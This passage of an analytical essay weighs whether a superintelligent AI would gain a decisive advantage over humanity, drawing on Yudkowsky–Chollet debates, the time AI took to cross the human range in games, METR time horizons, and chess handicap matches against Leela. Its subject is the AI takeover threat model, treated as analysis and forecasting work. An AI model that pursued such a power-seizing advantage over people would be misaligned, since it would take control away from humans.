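The same is true of returns to intelligence. Chollet wrote in 2017 that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, so a defender who expects much faster progress from better minds disagrees with him about things that people can observe fairly soon. Barnett and his co-authors already expect AI to become very powerful, but gradually and with that power widely distributed. The defender has far fewer early observations to cite against them, and most concern how suddenly AI becomes powerful and how concentrated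 that power is.

Another commenter in the MIRI thread objected that a claim can be falsifiable even if its negation is not. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he will never return, but his failure to come tomorrow would not refute the claim that he will. Kokotajlo replied that someone who expects a return must give some probability to it happening tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against it, and enough of those days would almost refute it.

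This reply works only if the believer gives a rate. Suppose S implies a 10% chance each year that an AI will beat a much better-resourced human opponent in some contest that matters, and W implies no chance of it. Ten years without such a win would lower a 50% belief in S to about 26%. If the believer gives neither a rate nor a level of AI ability at which the win should happen, those ten years don't lower the belief at all, and the objection is right. Defenders can claim Kokotajlo's symmetry if they give such numbers.

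Yudkowsky argues in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) that a belief isn't more likely to be true because it is easier to refute. If one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads, the next toss has an even chance of refuting only the second person, but that is no reason to conclude that coins picked up in the street always land heads. This is right, but a belief that risks refutation can also become more probable by surviving a test, while one that never risks refutation stays at its prior probability. Ten heads in a row would favour the always-heads theory over the fair-coin theory by a likelihood ratio of 1,024, enough to raise its probability from one in ten thousand to about 9%.

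Most of the essay is a dialogue about an investment fund whose earlier investors got back 144% of their money after two years. The fund's spokesman says the past record is the only scientific guide, and calls a doubter's theory unfalsifiable because the doubter can't say when the fund will collapse. An honest fund and a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money would have the same record so far. Yudkowsky concludes that people must decide on other grounds, such as how common each kind of fund is. The example describes the problem with the human record well. But people have seen many funds of both kinds and no superintelligence, so the other grounds are much weaker for judging superintelligence.

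### Who has the burden of proof

If both sides predict the same things for now, critics might say that the side making the extraordinary claim should lose by default. The commenter 1a3orn argued along these lines in the thread about *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*. If someone predicted an asteroid strike, people would expect to be told where in the sky the asteroid will appear before they moved into underground bunkers. Similarly, 1a3orn argued, anyone whose understanding of intelligence makes them 99% sure of doom should be able to use it to make other predictions.

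Another commenter there replied that the burden of proof depends on how confident the claim is. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will kill everyone must support that figure, but so must someone who is sure that the chance is below 5%. This seems right, and it applies to some sceptics. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues put the chance that any single person or AI agent will have more power than everyone else combined within ten years at below 0.001%. Having that much power is nearly the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. The commenter called the figure a guess, but endorsed it. Even someone who gave strong returns only a 1% chance would need further assumptions to accept the figure, for example that the chance of a sufficiently capable AI arriving in those ten years is below one in a thousand.

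The burden of proof may also refer to who has to justify a policy. MIRI wants governments to stop frontier AI development worldwide, which would be very costly, so people can reasonably ask it for evidence. The commenter who tied the burden to confidence thinks uncertainty is enough to justify stopping, given the harm a mistake might do. That argument is about what to do at a given probability, so it isn't a reason to raise the probability.

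Sceptics also protect their view when they dismiss each machine victory as narrow. Chollet wrote in the 2017 essay that AI was "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", and gave Go as an example. This was a fair description at the time, and it was part of Chollet's original argument. It becomes an evasion if sceptics call every later win narrow too, without having said what a broad one would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor avoided this by committing to claims about forecasting and persuasion.

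Defenders have also changed their position. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a program that would improve itself into a superintelligence. By the time he answered Chollet, he preferred the term "capability gain", meaning any growth in a system's power from more resources or better design, and noted that Go programs had improved very fast without improving themselves. A critic in the MIRI thread says that Yudkowsky had also mocked neural networks, the approach that now dominates AI, and played down the importance of computing power. These mistakes are a reason to trust his forecasts of AI development less, but they are weaker evidence against strong returns to intelligence, because how people build an AI doesn't settle how much power its abilities bring.

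### A general rule that has already failed

Chollet assumes that the best humans mark the limit of what a mind can achieve. Yudkowsky replies on the MIRI site that this is false as a general rule, because AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human play at Go. A critic may still hold that the rule is true of science, business or politics, but then needs to explain what makes those domains different, as Yudkowsky asks.

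He makes the same demand about a rule more directly relevant to decisive advantage, that no single agent can get much further on a problem than human civilization has after working hard on it. Chess programs refuted this rule, so anyone who claims it still holds for designing better AI has to explain why.

Chollet's own explanation was that intelligence is always specialised, so success in one domain is weak evidence of success in others. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that people don't face all possible problems. The world is full of patterns, and some methods can learn many more of them than others can.

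His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from the tosses instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a chance of heads equal to:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about two-thirds. For a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the rule does almost as well as the fixed method after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate settles near one-third and never captures the pattern, whereas a person soon notices it and then predicts every toss. Yudkowsky places AlphaGo Zero between Laplace's rule and a human in this series,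 and sees no sharp break at which machines must stop.

The example shows that generality comes in degrees, which is enough to answer the theorem, but not that a more general learner will do well where feedback is slow. A Go program can play itself millions of times and use the rules to determine the winner as soon as each game ends. Nobody can practise wars or elections like that. A critic could therefore say that human limits still roughly hold wherever a learner must wait a long time to find out whether it was right. This would be the kind of special case Yudkowsky asks for, and an AI that far outdid the best people in such a domain would refute it.

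Showing that the old rule is false also doesn't settle whether greater ability would be decisive, even if returns to ability are strong. A commenter in the MIRI thread observed that everyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett asked why the future should resemble a chess match, with all the humans as one player and all the AIs as the other, and why one side's gain must be the other's loss. He also asked what winning would mean, since getting richer than everyone else is very different from killing them.

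### What defenders say would change their minds

Defenders have made predictions. In the thread under *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, the commenter who gave the burning-room example listed several from about a decade earlier that looked good by then. They were that AI would become general within a lifetime and perhaps within 10 to 20 years, that it would act as an agent instead of a tool, and that companies and countries would race to build it at the expense of safety. Another commenter answered that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made the main ones in the 1990s. These predictions concern how AI would develop, not how much power a given lead in ability should bring, so their success is little evidence for a decisive advantage.

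Attempts to arrange bets have had the same trouble. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes, and objects to, a commenter who complains that they tried to agree a bet about AI risk with Soares and failed. The commenter adds that the AI researcher Paul Christiano spent a long time trying to get Yudkowsky to bet, which produced little more than a wager on when AI would solve an International Mathematical Olympiad challenge. That wager was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, so its result would give little evidence about whether mathematical ability brings power.

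A defender who bets on the event itself and wins may not be alive to collect. Two commenters on the essay by Barnett and colleagues discussed a bet that avoids this problem: the sceptic pays first, and the defender repays more later if the world is still normal. The sceptic expected investments to grow 7.5% a year, which multiplies money by 1.92 over nine years, and saw a 25% risk of never being repaid for ordinary reasons. The sceptic therefore needed at least 1.92/0.75, or 2.56 times the original stake. A defender who discounts future money at the same rate and intends to repay should accept that multiple if they see more than a 25% chance that money will be worthless by then. The terms are workable, but money might also become worthless because AI had made everyone rich, so the bet wouldn't specifically test whether AI would gain a decisive advantage.

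*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* proposes a different wager, in which an AI company stakes its reputation on a public claim about its ability to control its own systems. The claim would have to be testable, bear strongly on whether extreme safety measures are necessary, get the attention of the public and politicians, and be acceptable to the company. The post leaves open what that claim would be. A good one could bear on decisiveness, because the company would start with nearly all the money, staff and physical control, and the AI would have to win on ability.

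MIRI's strategy post gives a reason to expect few decisive tests. It says that the capabilities that worry MIRI most can't really be demonstrated, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". MIRI supports other groups' efforts to demonstrate earlier, weaker versions, but it doesn't say which should appear first or what it would conclude if they failed to appear. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave some questions unsettled, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

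On decisiveness, neither Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet, nor his dialogue about the investment fund, nor MIRI's strategy post names a result that would lower its author's confidence. Defenders have come closer to naming tests of continuation. The blogger Scott Alexander has proposed one in which AI systems compete with the best human forecasters. Yudkowsky also gave some rough figures in his 2017 answer to Chollet, published by MIRI, while disputing Chollet's statement that brains were never a bottleneck.

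He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can do no new physics or biology experiments. He suggested that their progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, and contrasted this with computers a thousand times faster, which he thought would speed up today's researchers by at most a factor of 5. He offered the 50 as an illustration, but people can still work out what it requires. Let w be the share of a project's original time that the researchers would still spend waiting for results, after choosing smaller and quicker experiments. Faster thinking shortens only the rest, so the speedup is:

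1 / (w + (1 − w)/1000)

For the speedup to equal 50, w must be about 0.019, so waiting can take up only about 2% of the original time. If it takes up 20%, the speedup can't exceed 5, however fast the researchers think. Records of how researchers spend their time would give only an upper estimate of w, because laboratories might be able to shrink some experiments and still get useful results. They would have to test how far. A value near 20% would count heavily against Yudkowsky's estimate, and one near 2% would count against Chollet.

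## Whether the human range is narrow, and what AI's passage through it shows

The narrow-range reply depends on the claim that the human range is small. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a line on which the village idiot and Einstein are very close together. The line has no units, so no one can check the drawing without knowing what its distances measure.

### The same minds on two scales

Suppose a mouse, an average person and Einstein have abilities of 1, 6 and 7, and a mind of ability a produces 10^a units of useful work. Einstein is then close to the average person, and returns are steep, because each extra point of ability multiplies output by ten. We could also measure ability as b = 10^a.

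| | Ability a | Ability b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average person | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Einstein | 7 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

On the first scale, the gap between the average person and Einstein is a fifth of the gap between the mouse and the average person. On the second, where output is proportional to ability, it is nine times that gap. Changing the scale doesn't change how clever anyone is or how much they produce, so Yudkowsky's diagram and the everyday picture he drew it to correct can both be accurate drawings of the same three minds.

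So "Einstein is close to the average person" and "returns to intelligence are steep" are each true on one scale and false on the other. The ratio of spreads in the range-restriction formula also changes with the scale. Statements about results don't change. Einstein produces ten times as much as the average person on either scale, and a player who beats another nine times in ten does so whatever scale we use for their abilities.

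A critic and a defender could therefore agree about the outcome of every possible contest and still argue about whether the human range is narrow. For their disagreement to be factual, they need to agree on a unit for measuring the range. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, considers two units. They are performance on tasks that people care about and development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that reaches a given level.

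The human range looks wide when measured by performance. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were probably already above average. Still, a defender of the narrow-range reply can accept a factor of ten and say it is tiny next to what a superintelligence could do, which nobody can check yet.

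Measuring the human range by development effort is more useful because we can then predict that, if the range is narrow, AI will pass quickly from the bottom to the top.

### How long programs took

Scott Alexander illustrated this prediction with hypothetical dates in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein on January 2. Alexander had once found the argument convincing, partly because of Go. No program had beaten a professional in an even game as of September 2015, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

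Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts looked at longer periods and at more tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are rougher than they look, though no plausible correction would shorten the decades-long crossings to days. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a graph whose underlying data the researchers couldn't find. It dates the end of the crossing to 2006 instead of 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020)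 relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which rarely played in tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that the 1956 program was at least as good as a beginner partly from the rise in IBM's share price when the company showed the program to shareholders. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) counts a win over one strong professional as the end of the crossing, and the program's advantage depended partly on how fast it was allowed to give commands.

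Photographs are the exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test in which the player gets five guesses at what a picture contains. The untrained human level was the median score of five people (the researchers and some friends), which was 81% right. The trained level came from one annotator who had practised on hundreds of images and got 94.9% right. With a less practised beginner or a more practised expert, AI would have appeared to take longer to cross the human range.

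AI progressed more slowly on medical images. Programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below the level of a human expert but took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

Progress in chess can also be measured in Elo ratings, which are used to calculate the expected result of a game between any two players. The best programs' rating rose from about 800 to 2902 in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 points a year. It then rose 47 points a year, reaching 3558 by July 2020. The early and late ratings come from different sources, so the two rates are only roughly comparable, but progress doesn't seem to have sped up or slowed down much when programs passed the best humans.

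Defenders of the narrow-range reply can make a good objection to the board-game figures. A chess beginner is weak mainly from lack of practice, so the gap between beginner and champion reflects differences in training as well as ability, and only ability matters to the reply. AI Impacts grants that general intelligence may behave differently for this reason. A better starting point would be an untalented player who had practised for years, but nobody seems to have measured how long AI took to get from that level to champion level.

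### Alexander's attempts to save the argument

Alexander found the data persuasive but still thought a mouse must be much further from an average person than the average person is from Einstein. He tried several ways to reconcile the data with this view.

The first came from Grace, who argued that harmful mutations make people differ in ability no matter how hard intelligence is to design. AI Impacts illustrated this with a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because of a broken part. Someone could fix a broken fuel tank in an afternoon, but the first person to build a car that fast from scratch might need two centuries of other people's engineering. An engineer whose car has matched the slowest one in the yard therefore shouldn't expect to match the fastest soon. This explains why similar human brains don't imply that AI will cross the human range quickly. Alexander objected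 that it leaves the gap between the mouse and the average person just as large.

Perhaps people are bad at chess because brains evolved for other things. Alexander compares people playing chess to a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. On this theory, weak chess players use hardly any of their brainpower, and AI should cross the human range faster on tasks that brains evolved for. Driving seems to be one, since it mostly involves recognising objects and moving around them. But in 2017 Alexander's impression was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

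Alternatively, machines may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. Alexander thought this was true but found it odd that the average fell there so often.

Finally, Alexander considered the possibility that the human range really is wide. He imagined a scale on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reached chimpanzee level in five years and kept up the same pace would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, and would spend most of that time within the human range. He used brain size as rough evidence. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimpanzee brains reach about 500, which is about 550 below the smallest in the sample.

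Alexander also tried a measure that adjusts brain size for body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). He didn't know which comparison to use, and he couldn't have decided from the data, because this is the scale problem again.

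The wide-range theory weakens the narrow-range reply because it makes the human record more informative about returns to intelligence. But as Slate Star Codex points out, the theory also suggests that evolution raised intelligence enormously in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Someone who accepts the theory and gives up the view that the human range is narrow therefore gains an argument for continuation, the claim that returns keep rising past the most able humans.

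### Yudkowsky's concession

By 2025 chatbots had spent several years between the village idiot and Einstein, and a post on Twitter called the diagram completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the two, partly out of youthful idealism. He added that AI had spent less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years, in that range. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

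People then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One AI safety researcher had long regarded the diagram as the most obvious example of him being wrong about how AI would develop. Others objected that the diagram was about how much room there is above Einstein, which no chatbot had tested, and the researcher withdrew the criticism. Yudkowsky replied that there was no need to. He said he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein, and hadn't been talking about the space above.

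Yudkowsky treated his view of how fast AI would cross the human range as a mistake, so at least one version of the claim that the range is narrow was falsifiable, and the evidence went against it. This doesn't affect his claim about the space above Einstein, which concerns a different part of the intelligence scale.

Some defenders thought he had conceded too much. Language models learn from human writing, and it is much easier to collect billions of pages by ordinary people than by geniuses. So a model might quickly reach ordinary human level and then slow down because it has run out of examples to copy. Others argued that models make up for modest intelligence with huge amounts of knowledge, so their test scores don't show where they belong on Yudkowsky's line. Either explanation could be right. But if today's models don't belong on the line, defenders can't use their rapid progress as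 evidence. That includes the gold-medal standard two systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, less than a year after the first good reasoning models.

### What time horizons measure

The best-known current measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long successful attempts take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

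AI time horizons have grown fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), describes a rise from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart, though the second figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), updated the chart in November with tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

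The horizon tracks the length of work a model can do. It gives little information about which people the model has overtaken, so it is weak evidence that AI crossed the human range quickly. The task times come from professionals with about five years' experience on average, so the scale doesn't mark where people of low ability would fall. A 12-hour task is one that takes such a professional 12 hours, and a weak programmer might never finish it.

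In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if METR's task times were off by as much as individual workers typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little under five months of progress if horizons double every four months. The doubling time held up well in the reanalysis. So on these tasks, the gap between a typical professional and a noticeably faster one equals roughly five months of AI progress, which is some evidence that the human range in software is narrow near the top.

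The distances are much larger in other areas. METR (2026) puts horizons for using a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower than for software, partly because the models see poorly. If these horizons also double every four months, that gap is about 21 to 27 months of progress. METR also had models design new tests of AI for its staff to judge, a task closer to a researcher's work. Newsroom America says the staff found none of the designs useful, but that the newest models had moved in a year from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it. That change was fast compared with chess but slow compared with Alexander's one day.

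### Whether passage time is the right measure

Defenders can reply that the time AI takes to cross the human range depends on how hard people work on it and how much they spend. Suppose that well-trained Go players, from the least to the most talented, span ten handicap stones, and that doubling the size of a program's neural network is worth one stone. Crossing the range then takes ten doublings, which makes the network about 1,000 times larger. The same range takes 20 years to cross if developers double the network every two years, and a little over three years if they double it every four months.

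This is correct, but it also applies to fast crossings. Spending on AI has risen enormously, so if the decades AI took to cross the human range in chess aren't evidence that the range is wide, the recent growth in time horizons isn't evidence that it is narrow.

Defenders would also need another unit, and the obvious one, computing power, doesn't help them in chess. If the computers available to chess programmers doubled in speed every two years, they became more than 20 million times faster over the 49 years of progress, and the programs improved as well. A commenter under the Slate Star Codex post pointed out that early chess programs examined every possible sequence of moves to a certain depth, so each further move multiplied the work, while people learn patterns that let them ignore nearly all of those sequences. The factor of 20 million may therefore reflect an inefficient method more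 than the distance between two human brains. Alexander replied that this made it even stranger that the two methods so often work about equally well.

The appeal to effort and spending is a retreat if a defender makes it after seeing the data from chess and offers no new prediction. The one new prediction that followed from a narrow human range was that AI would cross it quickly. A supporter who now says that time was never the right measure has turned a claim that failed a test into one that can't be tested. It is more respectable to name another unit in advance. A defender could predict, for example, that the next time a model performs like a weak but well-trained human at some skill, developers will need less than a hundredfold increase in training compute to match the best human. AI companies could check that from their own records.

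Even a successful prediction of this kind would establish less than the narrow-range reply needs. A range is narrow only in comparison with something else. Once researchers have chosen a unit, they can test whether the human range is narrow compared with the distance from a mouse to a human, without knowing anything about minds above the human level. But the reply compares the human range with the gap between people and a superintelligence, and the effects of that gap depend on how much further ability can go and on the return curve above the human level. Nobody can test narrowness in this second sense separately from continuation.

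The time programs take to cross the human range is also not a reliable guide to how much they will improve beyond it. They took roughly four or five decades to cross it in both chess and draughts. Chess programs then gained another 650 Elo points by 2020, and AI Impacts knew of no upper limit. A draughts program matched the world champion in 1994, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no program can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

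## What superhuman game programs show

Board games are the one domain where machines have been far above the human range for years, so people can see directly what the extra ability achieves and can measure the break-even handicap with odds games, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces.

### How AlphaGo Zero passed human play

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2017 to learn Go from the rules alone. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position and estimates who will win. A search then looks ahead from the position 1,600 times, concentrating on promising moves, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays games against itself, using the search to choose each move. Training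 adjusts the network so that its first choices move closer to the search's choices and its estimates move closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero started with random play and within 36 hours was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that program by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. This network predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day.

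Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero's success at Go against Chollet's rule that the best humans mark the limit of any mind. He points out on the MIRI site that even von Neumann could not have worked out Go alone and then beaten the best players, who learn from a vast store of other people's games. He then asks why anyone should trust the rule when it implies that no AI can clean out the stock market because no person has. AlphaGo Zero's success cannot show whether the stock market is another exception.

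Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI would become powerful, and expected a faster rise than Hanson did. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he says that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because reality was more extreme than his own position. So AlphaGo favours his side of the debate, but he can't claim to have predicted it.

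### What a gap in Elo ratings means

In the Elo formula, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, a player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player 200 points ahead should score about 76%, and a player 400 points ahead about 91%. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used the formula to estimate an amateur's chances against Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. titotal's own rating is about 1100, so D is 2449. Dividing by 400 gives 6.12, and 10 to the power of 6.12 is about 1.3 million, so the amateur should score about one point in 1.3 million games. titotal suspects that the real chance is even lower, and that a win would require stumbling on a bug in Stockfish.

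Nobody has played a million such games to check. Ratings this far apart depend on a chain of players in between, each of whom has played others of roughly similar strength. The formula assumes the odds multiply along the chain, so if A is a 10-to-1 favourite over B, and B over C, then A is a 100-to-1 favourite over C. The formula works well for small rating gaps. DeepMind rated the final version of AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days, 327 points above an earlier program called AlphaGo Master. The formula gives an expected score of 87 out of 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89.

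*Truth from Zero* (2017) reports that the same version was rated more than 1,500 Elo points above the best human player, so the best human should win fewer than one game in 5,000. That lead is larger than the gap between a champion and a strong professional. But Elo points measure results within a single game, so nobody can convert a 1,500-point lead in Go into a lead in general ability, or even into chess points.

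### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 titotal played chess against Stockfish with pieces removed from Stockfish's side, to find out what handicap would make the games even. Without a knight, Stockfish still won every time. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to get a win, a win rate of roughly 2%. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games and titotal won the other half. Without its queen, Stockfish lost the first three games and won only one of ten.

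The winning plan was to swap pieces. Players usually count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so Stockfish starts without its queen at 30 points against the amateur's 39. Once all the bishops and knights have been swapped, the score is 18 against 27. The amateur's lead has grown from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish has few pieces left to set traps with.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity facing a superintelligence to an amateur facing a grandmaster. Miles's point was that the amateur can't expect to win, whatever the details. titotal replied that the amateur can win with an extra queen, and that there will always be some imbalance of resources too large for any intelligence to overcome. titotal did not claim to know what would correspond to a queen in a real conflict.

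A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, made a similar numerical argument about AlphaZero, which DeepMind developed from AlphaGo Zero to play chess as well as Go. The post put AlphaZero's chess rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 Elo points. Playing without a queen would then lower AlphaZero's rating to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 "should reliably crush" it. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero would score about one point in 300 games against the grandmaster.

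titotal's post already contained reasons for doubt. It quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who says that a handicap is worth less to weaker players because they lose so many pieces by accident. A knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, the rank below grandmaster, but perhaps only 50 to an average eight-year-old. Yet titotal estimated that an extra queen raised a player rated 1100 to the equivalent of about 3900. A gain of 2,800 points at that level suggests that Stockfish played these games badly. titotal also said that a human grandmaster might do better than an AI at rook odds, by choosing traps that the particular opponent would find difficult.

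### Programs trained to play from behind

Volunteers have since built programs that choose traps in this way. They started from Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learns by the same method as AlphaGo Zero. At first they only added a setting called contempt, which bases the program's calculations on weaker replies. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that networks trained specially for odds games proved much stronger. According to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), the team trained the new network on knight-odds games it generated between Leela and an engine that imitated strong human players.

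In an unofficial match of fairly quick games, that network started each game a knight down against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. The best previous result against grandmasters at that handicap and speed was by the program Komodo Dragon, which won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches. The network scored 83% and Komodo Dragon 33%, a difference of about 400 Elo points if their opponents were equally strong.

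Later matches used larger handicaps. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Both matches were at blitz speed, with a few minutes per player. He also drew a match with an extra queen, in even faster games.

People play worse when they are short of time, so a slow tournament in Jerusalem on November 29, 2025, tested the program harder. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, an account from the organisers' side, describes 31 games in which the program played without a rook. The humans, rated from 1900 to 2463, had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. The program moved at blitz speed on a home computer that handled up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

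That is 22 points out of 31, or 71%. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player rated 155 points above the opposition. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so the program performed at 2321 without a rook. The true figure may be higher, since many opponents were young players whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength. All five human winners scored at least 97% on an accuracy measure that compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices.

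At blitz speed, the same program played rook-odds games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against opponents with an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909. The difference of almost 600 points between this rating and the Jerusalem result is mostly due to how long the humans had to think.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a 2026 challenge in which Leela played without a queen and its human opponents played without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the humans an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, lost on his first day of trying but eventually won by 20 to 14.

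Slow games remain much harder for the programs. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin won two games, drew five and lost one in a classical match against Leela at knight odds (*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). In a faster knight-odds match, the grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Liang won none of the ten games at the fastest speed.

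We can use these results to sketch the break-even curve that a test of decisiveness would need. Leela Chess Zero estimates that, in slow games, the program would score half against players rated about 2600 at knight odds and 2400 at rook odds. In blitz, the figures are about 2900 at rook odds and somewhere near 2400 at queen odds. The same source values a missing rook at about 4 pawns and a missing queen at about 8, so in blitz, widening the rating gap by about 500 points doubles the handicap the program can give. The curve shows no sign of levelling off over this range, although the estimates are rough and the team trained different networks for the two handicaps.

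### Why a model of human error helps

An ordinary chess program looks for the move that gives the best result against the best possible replies. This works very well from an even position. But in a lost position, every move loses against perfect play, so the program's search does little to favor moves that a human would find difficult to answer.

Suppose a program in a losing position has two moves. After the first, almost any sensible reply keeps the opponent's win, and a human goes wrong 5% of the time. After the second, only one reply wins, and a human misses it 60% of the time. An ordinary program may choose the first because that move delays the loss longer. A program designed to account for human mistakes chooses the second. Kaufman argues similarly in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that allowing a well-hidden checkmate can be better than giving up a rook,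 because even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the risk of this approach with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who chooses at random can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, but can't win on average either. Against an opponent who throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always throwing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses every round. The risk of being predictable matters less to a player who starts a queen down, and so has almost nothing to lose, than to one who starts level.

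The effect is large enough to reverse the benefit of thinking longer. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how often a version of Leela, playing without its queen, beat a fixed opponent with each of two kinds of search.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search tries the opponent's best replies more and more often, so the longer it runs, the closer its simulated opponent comes to perfect play. Search-contempt does this only for a set number of steps, then picks the opponent's replies at random in the proportions it had tried them up to that point. The simulated opponent can therefore still make mistakes while the search for the program's own moves goes deeper. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 Elo points against humans online.

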